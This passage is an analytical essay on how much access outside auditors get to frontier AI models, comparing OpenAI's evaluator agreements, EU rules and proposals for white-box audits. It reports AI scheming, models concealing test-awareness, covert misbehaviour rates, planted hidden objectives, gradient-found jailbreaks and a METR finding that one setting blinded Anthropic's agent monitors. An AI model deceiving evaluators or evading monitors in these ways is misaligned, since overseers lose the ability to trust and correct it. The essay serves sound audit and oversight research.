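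The agreements followed on 16 November. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation. The list includes checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with researchers. All four groups can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the broadest assignment, in which a team of six will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, and records of how it intervened in training. The team could use those records to determine whether OpenAI ever rewarded or penalised what a model wrote in its reasoning,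 which auditors cannot determine by querying the model.

METR's agreement with OpenAI gives it detailed access, but only to study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) run to date. METR can sample checkpoints, read transcripts from training and evaluation, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. Within those limits it sets its own priorities. Successive checkpoints let it compare a model with earlier versions. Szablewski and colleagues got their best results from such comparisons, but they compared activations, and METR's terms mention only sampling.

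Transluce will study the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms of the four:

- For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw reasoning.
- They can also read selected internal evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and safety documents.
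- They can ask for more access. OpenAI decides, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI approves the staff in advance. It provides computing power, devices and a workspace, but does not pay Transluce.
- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models.

Because of the last restriction, the public won't learn what Transluce finds in the same models that the EU's Act may not cover. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. It plans a more complete assessment in early 2027 and will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under.

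### Which agreements include internals

Of OpenAI's four agreements, only Goodfire's clearly includes activations, since its researchers will use the company's platform to analyse model internals. The other three mainly offer models to query, reasoning to read and records to search. Access to a "checkpoint", a set of saved weights, may only allow an evaluator to send it prompts, as METR's terms suggest. Apollo's terms are less specific, and its tools might include more. None of the four groups appears to have the right to take away a copy of the weights.

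This division of work leaves a gap. One claim Apollo will assess is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. Written reasoning is weak evidence for that claim because a model could leave the subversion out of it, as Claude left its suspicion out of its written output in the blackmail test. Goodfire will have the access needed to look for unwritten reasoning in OpenAI's models, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

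Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, believing it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. He leaves readers to judge what that implies about its motives.

### The dispute over scope

Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. NPR quotes several critics, including Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. She considers employees valuable because they can point out what evaluators have missed. "Nobody has access to internal Slack", she added, referring to the tool staff use to discuss their work.

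Under the rules for Apollo, if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a private worry has little reason to raise it that way. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

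OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

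Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the agreements meet OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, and he welcomes them because OpenAI made them voluntarily. But he thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. For an auditor studying internal representations, the lack of a Slack account matters less than the lack of access to activations, which has drawn much less public criticism.

The table compares the terms. The "rung" column gives the highest level of model access that the known terms clearly support.

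| Rule or agreement | Who gets access | Versions | Rung | Duration | Right to publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Models on the EU market; internal-only models uncertain | An API or "further appropriate" means | Deadline set in each request | Experts bound by confidentiality |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators of signatories' models | Models under evaluation | "Appropriate" | "Appropriate" | Depends on the contract |
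| AEF-1 | Evaluators whose agreements follow it | Depends on the evaluation | "Sufficient" for the property tested | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | None | None | None | Developers report third parties' involvement |
| US voluntary framework | The US government | Leading models before release | Unclear | Up to 30 days before release | Unclear |
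| METR on the Hugging Face break-in | Three researchers | No queries to the main model | Below text-only: logs | Six days | METR published a report |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Internal systems, as for Anthropic's risk teams | Unclear; may include activations | About 11 weeks for the first large report | No veto; Anthropic can redact |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints | Text; more is possible | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
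| METR at OpenAI | METR staff | Checkpoints from one training run | Text | First of two planned assessments | Yes, with redactions and possible delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI | A handful, at least one internal-only | Text with raw reasoning | Six weeks | Released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Models in training | Activations | Continuing | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers come first |

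## Proposals for specifying access, and the objections

A developer and an auditor can read words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient" very differently. Researchers have proposed several ways to make these terms more exact, but developers have reasons to resist most of these proposals.

### The case against text-only audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs has to guess which inputs matter, because there are too many to try. The auditor also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to help a locksmith, for example, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter the developer put in front of it.

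Their best evidence concerns attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Gradients show an auditor which changes to a prompt will push the model towards a harmful reply, while an auditor who sees only text has to search by trial and error. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by a gradient-based search on an open model and then tried on the closed ones. Retraining also helps auditors, because a few harmful examples can restore abilities that safety training only suppressed.

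The paper is less convincing on how a model's internals could show that a problem is absent. Its example is a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. Casper and colleagues say that if no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any set of replies. But a capable model almost certainly encodes what a user has just said about their politics, whether or not it flatters them. And if a classifier did fail, the reason might be that the auditor picked the wrong layer.

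Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests, which they call outside-the-box access. Their least demanding proposal is that every audit should disclose the access and methods it used. *Audit Cards* (2025) turns this into a template, based on a survey of 28 earlier works. The template covers the auditor's identity and resources, the scope and methods of the evaluation, the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the results.

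*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum for any audit. Querying works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and gives evidence about the actual system instead of a description of it. The paper's claim that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice is too strong, because a developer can give auditors a different model and a model can behave differently under test. The paper does not settle when auditors need more access, so it is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues propose.

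### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and match each to one of the standards in the EU's Code of Practice.

| | AL1 | Added at AL2 | Added at AL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | Text, raw reasoning, training checkpoints, versions without safety training, power to switch off filters | Log-probabilities, control of sampling, retraining on the auditor's data, filter responses | Activations, gradients, full logits, retraining towards any goal, direct tests of filters |
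| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, details of safeguards | Methods of internal tests, settings used in deployment | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the audit |
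| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The main advantage of levels is that an evaluator can ask for AL2 without negotiating every item. Even AL1 would be a large improvement on the week of queries some evaluators have had. Charnock and colleagues think leading developers could provide AL2 now.

The levels fit audits of internal representations less well. Charnock and colleagues' definition of grey-box access includes reading activations, but their list for AL2 omits them. An auditor with AL2 could therefore retrain the model but might not be able to run a lie probe on it. Charnock and colleagues say that companies can mix levels, so a developer could add activations to AL2.

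The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, prefers to leave more to judgement. It says developers may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", depending on the model, the risk and the assessor. This avoids giving assessors deeper access than an audit needs. But it also lets the developer decide how closely assessors can look, though the developer has a stake in what they find.

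### Access set by the audit's aim

Goyal and colleagues propose setting access, data and computing power together, based on the purpose of the audit. In their experiments, extra queries helped most with measuring fairness, while access to one hidden layer helped most with detecting lies. Under their proposal, if a developer refuses to return activations, the auditor can ask for something else to make up for the loss, such as more queries. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful about such trades, arguing that a backdoor may stay hidden from an auditor with text-only access, even one who has the whole training dataset. The two views partly agree, because Goyal and colleagues also found cases in which no amount of data they tried made up for the missing layer.

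A regulator would have trouble applying the method directly, because the trade-offs between access and data that researchers measure on open models may not hold for a larger closed model. The idea that access should depend on the claim being tested doesn't rely on those measurements.

### Auditors inside the company

GovAI argues that some risks depend on a developer's internal systems, which no outside interface reproduces. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing one setting made the system misclassify agents' traffic, which made monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

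GovAI wants embedded assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and a developer that refused a request would have to give its reasons. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

Timing is another argument for embedding evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Axios that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). In a post on assessing whole training runs, Apollo Research asks for intermediate checkpoints, training records,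 reward signals, and an account of how the developer responded to warning signs.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, makes the most direct case for access to a model's internals. It cites an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which removing remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who can read the reasoning but not edit it could not run this experiment. Apollo also cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found unspoken suspicion of a test in 6.5% of cases and written suspicion in only 0.8%.

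Apollo therefore wants evaluators to get activations by default when they can reasonably suspect that a model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms. It also wants outside evaluators to get steering tools if the developer uses them to make its model less aware of being tested. The second request is hard to object to, because the developer has already built the tools and decided that its own tests need them.

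### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Developers worry that auditors will learn things that competitors would pay for. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's width, and evaluators working on site may overhear much more. GovAI proposes limiting what evaluators can see and take away by using company laptops, activity logs and separate rooms, and suggests a waiting period before they can join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work at a bank they supervised. Casper and colleagues note that developers regularly hire researchers from one another, so their own employees may pose a greater risk than auditors.

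These measures protect secrets during the audit, but the problem returns when the evaluator wants to publish, as happened with METR's report on Anthropic. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would limit the purposes of redactions and require a time limit on the process. GovAI would also have the evaluator state whether a redaction affects the report's conclusions. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator's judgement, unless a regulator or board could read the full version.

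GovAI mentions reassuring developers with a clause that lets them withdraw before publication. This could do harm, because companies could start several audits and publish only the ones that went well. A rule that allowed such clauses would at least have to require developers to disclose every audit that began.

Theft of the weights is a more serious danger, because an attacker who had them could remove the model's safeguards. But Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the developer's server but cannot copy the weights. The server would still have to limit which outputs it returns together, so that nobody could calculate the weights from them. Casper and colleagues also suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer says a request would reveal too much.

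Another scheme gives auditors complete access to a mock model, on which they write tests that they then submit to run on the real one. This keeps auditors away from the real weights, but it shows the developer every test in advance.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine the weaknesses of remote access for evaluations that go deeper than black-box testing. GovAI points out that remote evaluators usually log in over the internet, where attackers can steal their credentials. For the deepest access, working on site may therefore be safer for the developer as well as more useful to the auditor.

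A secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor that keeps its data hidden from the rest of the machine, could protect both sides. The developer could load the weights into it and the auditor could load the tests, and only the agreed results would come out. Charnock and colleagues call enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs promising, but say both probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale. Enclaves also require all parties to be online at once. Their paper also lists enclaves among the existing safeguards that make AL2 feasible, which seems too optimistic.

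| Safeguard | Evidence on large models |
| --- | --- |
| Running experiments on a server that keeps the weights | NDIF does this for open models with about 70 billion parameters. Charnock and colleagues knew of no white-box pilot on a closed model in January 2026. |
| On-site work with company devices | METR has worked this way at Anthropic and OpenAI. |
| Secure enclaves | Promising, but not yet efficient enough for reliable use at scale |
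| Zero-knowledge proofs | Full proofs are still far too slow for large models. |
| Confidentiality contracts and waiting periods | Contracts are already common in AI testing. The evidence for waiting periods comes from other industries. |

Auditors can get results through the first two safeguards, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether these safeguards keep a frontier model's secrets from a determined attacker. NDIF has less to protect because the weights of its models are already public.

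### Users' privacy and staff time

Activations can expose the text of a conversation, so sharing them puts users' privacy at risk unless the auditor writes the prompts. To test a claim about real use, the developer could run the auditor's probe on its own server and return only totals, such as the share of conversations in which the probe detected suspicion of the user. The auditor would need a way to check that the developer had run the probe on a fair sample. The AI Evaluator Forum accepts exceptions to access where they protect customers' data.

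Embedded assessments also take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff. GovAI replies that much of this work resembles taking on a new employee, and that standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce it. The shortage of organisations qualified to do these assessments is harder to fix, and evaluators' costs go beyond salaries. One evaluator told Axios that testing a model's ability to exploit unpublished software flaws would mean buying such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

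### Independence

An evaluator who shares an office with a developer's staff and hopes to be invited back may hesitate to publish unfavourable findings. The AI Evaluator Forum tries to limit this pressure with conditions on money and control. Developers should not own the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. They should bring in several organisations and let them say where they disagree. Evaluators would also need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unfavourable report.

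These conditions deal with pay better than they deal with access. A developer can decline to renew an arrangement, and no contract can fully remove that threat while assessments are voluntary. Illinois's SB 315, which GovAI cites, goes further by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, though the developers still choose whom to hire.

Auditors outside the company are a partial remedy. They can repeat the measurements that need only text, and a large difference in results would need to be explained. The AI Evaluator Forum says embedded evaluations should complement broader access for independent researchers, not replace it.

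### Are internals worth the trouble?

A developer could accept all of this and still question what an auditor would gain from access to activations. The best text-based tools outperform the activation tools in AuditBench, and lie probes often fail on new kinds of lie.

This is a good argument against giving every auditor every layer, but a much weaker one against giving activations to auditors whose claims depend on them. Some probes, for example, can tell a false denial from an identically worded true one, which no one could do from the text alone. The tools are also improving, and a rule that limited access to what today's best text-based method needs could keep auditors from using better ones. Casper and colleagues warn that norms of this kind tend to persist.

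Apollo Research adds that it is harder to train a model to have safe-looking activations than to write safe-looking text. That may be true, but training can also defeat activation monitors.

### Terms for three claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or falsify. A rule could likewise set access according to the claim being tested. The terms below illustrate this using evidence cited above and in earlier sections, and do not come from any existing rule. They cover three claims: that a behaviour occurs at a certain rate, that the model has no hidden objective, and that the audited model is the one customers use.

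| Term | Rate of a behaviour | No hidden objective | Same model as deployed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returned data | Text; log-probabilities where they make the estimate more precise | Text, raw reasoning, log-probabilities, activations, gradients, and searches of the training data | A hash of the weights and settings; replies from both interfaces; scores from the claimed model |
| Layers | None | Any layer the auditor names | None for comparing replies; all layers if the developer can commit to activations |
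| Query budget | 1,100 conversations per condition | 30,000 sampled prompts, plus directed searches | Six rounds of 200 requests, at times the auditor chooses |
| Model versions | The public version, with and without its filters | The final model, a version with fewer safeguards, checkpoints from each training stage, and test copies with planted objectives | Every version sold under the audited name |
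| Changing activations | No | Yes | No |
| Duration | 20 business days | More than 20 business days, and continuous where possible | As long as the developer cites the audit |
| Limits to disclose | How the auditor chose the prompts; signs that the model recognised a test | Which planted objectives the auditor missed; access refused; redactions | Dates, prompts and regions covered; substitutions the test could miss |

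For the first claim, the number of conversations needed to estimate a rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96²·p·(1 − p)/e²

Estimating a rate to within three percentage points requires 1,067 conversations in the worst case, when the rate is 50%. An auditor comparing refusals with and without the remark about dentistry would need that many for each version. They should be different conversations, because 1,067 replies to one prompt would measure only that prompt. About 3,000 conversations without a single case of a behaviour would support a claim that its rate is below 1 in 1,000. The rule should also state whether the auditor can write the start of the model's reply or edit its reasoning, since both can matter a great deal even when the auditor receives only text.

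No amount of access can prove the second claim. An auditor can say only that a specified search found nothing, and that the same search usually finds objectives of certain kinds. To support the latter statement, the terms include test copies of the model. The developer, or preferably a third party, would plant objectives in some copies and leave others clean, and the auditor would examine them without knowing which were which. An auditor who found the planted objectives in 20 out of 20 altered copies could claim, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 86% for objectives planted in that way. The clean copies would show how often the auditor raises false alarms. An objective that nobody planted might still be harder to find, since detection rates vary widely with the method of planting.

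The 30,000 prompts give a 95% chance of including a trigger that occurs in one prompt in 10,000. They would be unlikely to reveal a loyalty to one politician that appears only in very particular conversations, so the auditor also needs to search the training data. The auditor should be free to choose the layers, because descriptions from one layer have revealed a motive that descriptions from a later layer did not. At 300 tokens each, the prompts would produce about 147 GB of activations per layer in a model with 8,192 numbers per layer. An auditor could download a few layers and have the server analyse the rest.

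Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) breaks a related claim into parts that evaluators could check one by one. The developer would have to show that:

- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers
- strong tests found no tendency to do so
- the model never tried it when used inside the company
- monitors would detect reasoning about it.

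Three of these depend mainly on records and systems that no query to the model can replace.

For the third claim, the hash should cover the system prompt, filters and sampling settings as well as the weights, because any of them can change what customers get. The auditor should send the requests from ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't identify. If one round had a 42% chance of catching a particular substitution, as *API-TAIL*'s test did in one case, six independent rounds would catch it about 96% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 6.9% per round, an honest developer would have a 35% chance of failing at least once over those six rounds, so a failure should lead to a larger test before anyone accuses the developer of cheating. The rounds should mix short and long replies, since the same substitute went undetected in long ones.

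Auditors can compare replies this way now, although for a closed model the developer or a trusted laboratory has to calculate the scores. Signed statements from the hardware that serves customers would be better evidence, but a rule could require them only once developers can produce them at scale.

If a developer refuses some of these terms, the rule should limit what the auditor may claim. For example, an auditor who could not change the model's activations would not be allowed to report that the model refused the locksmith's request because it represented him as a liar.
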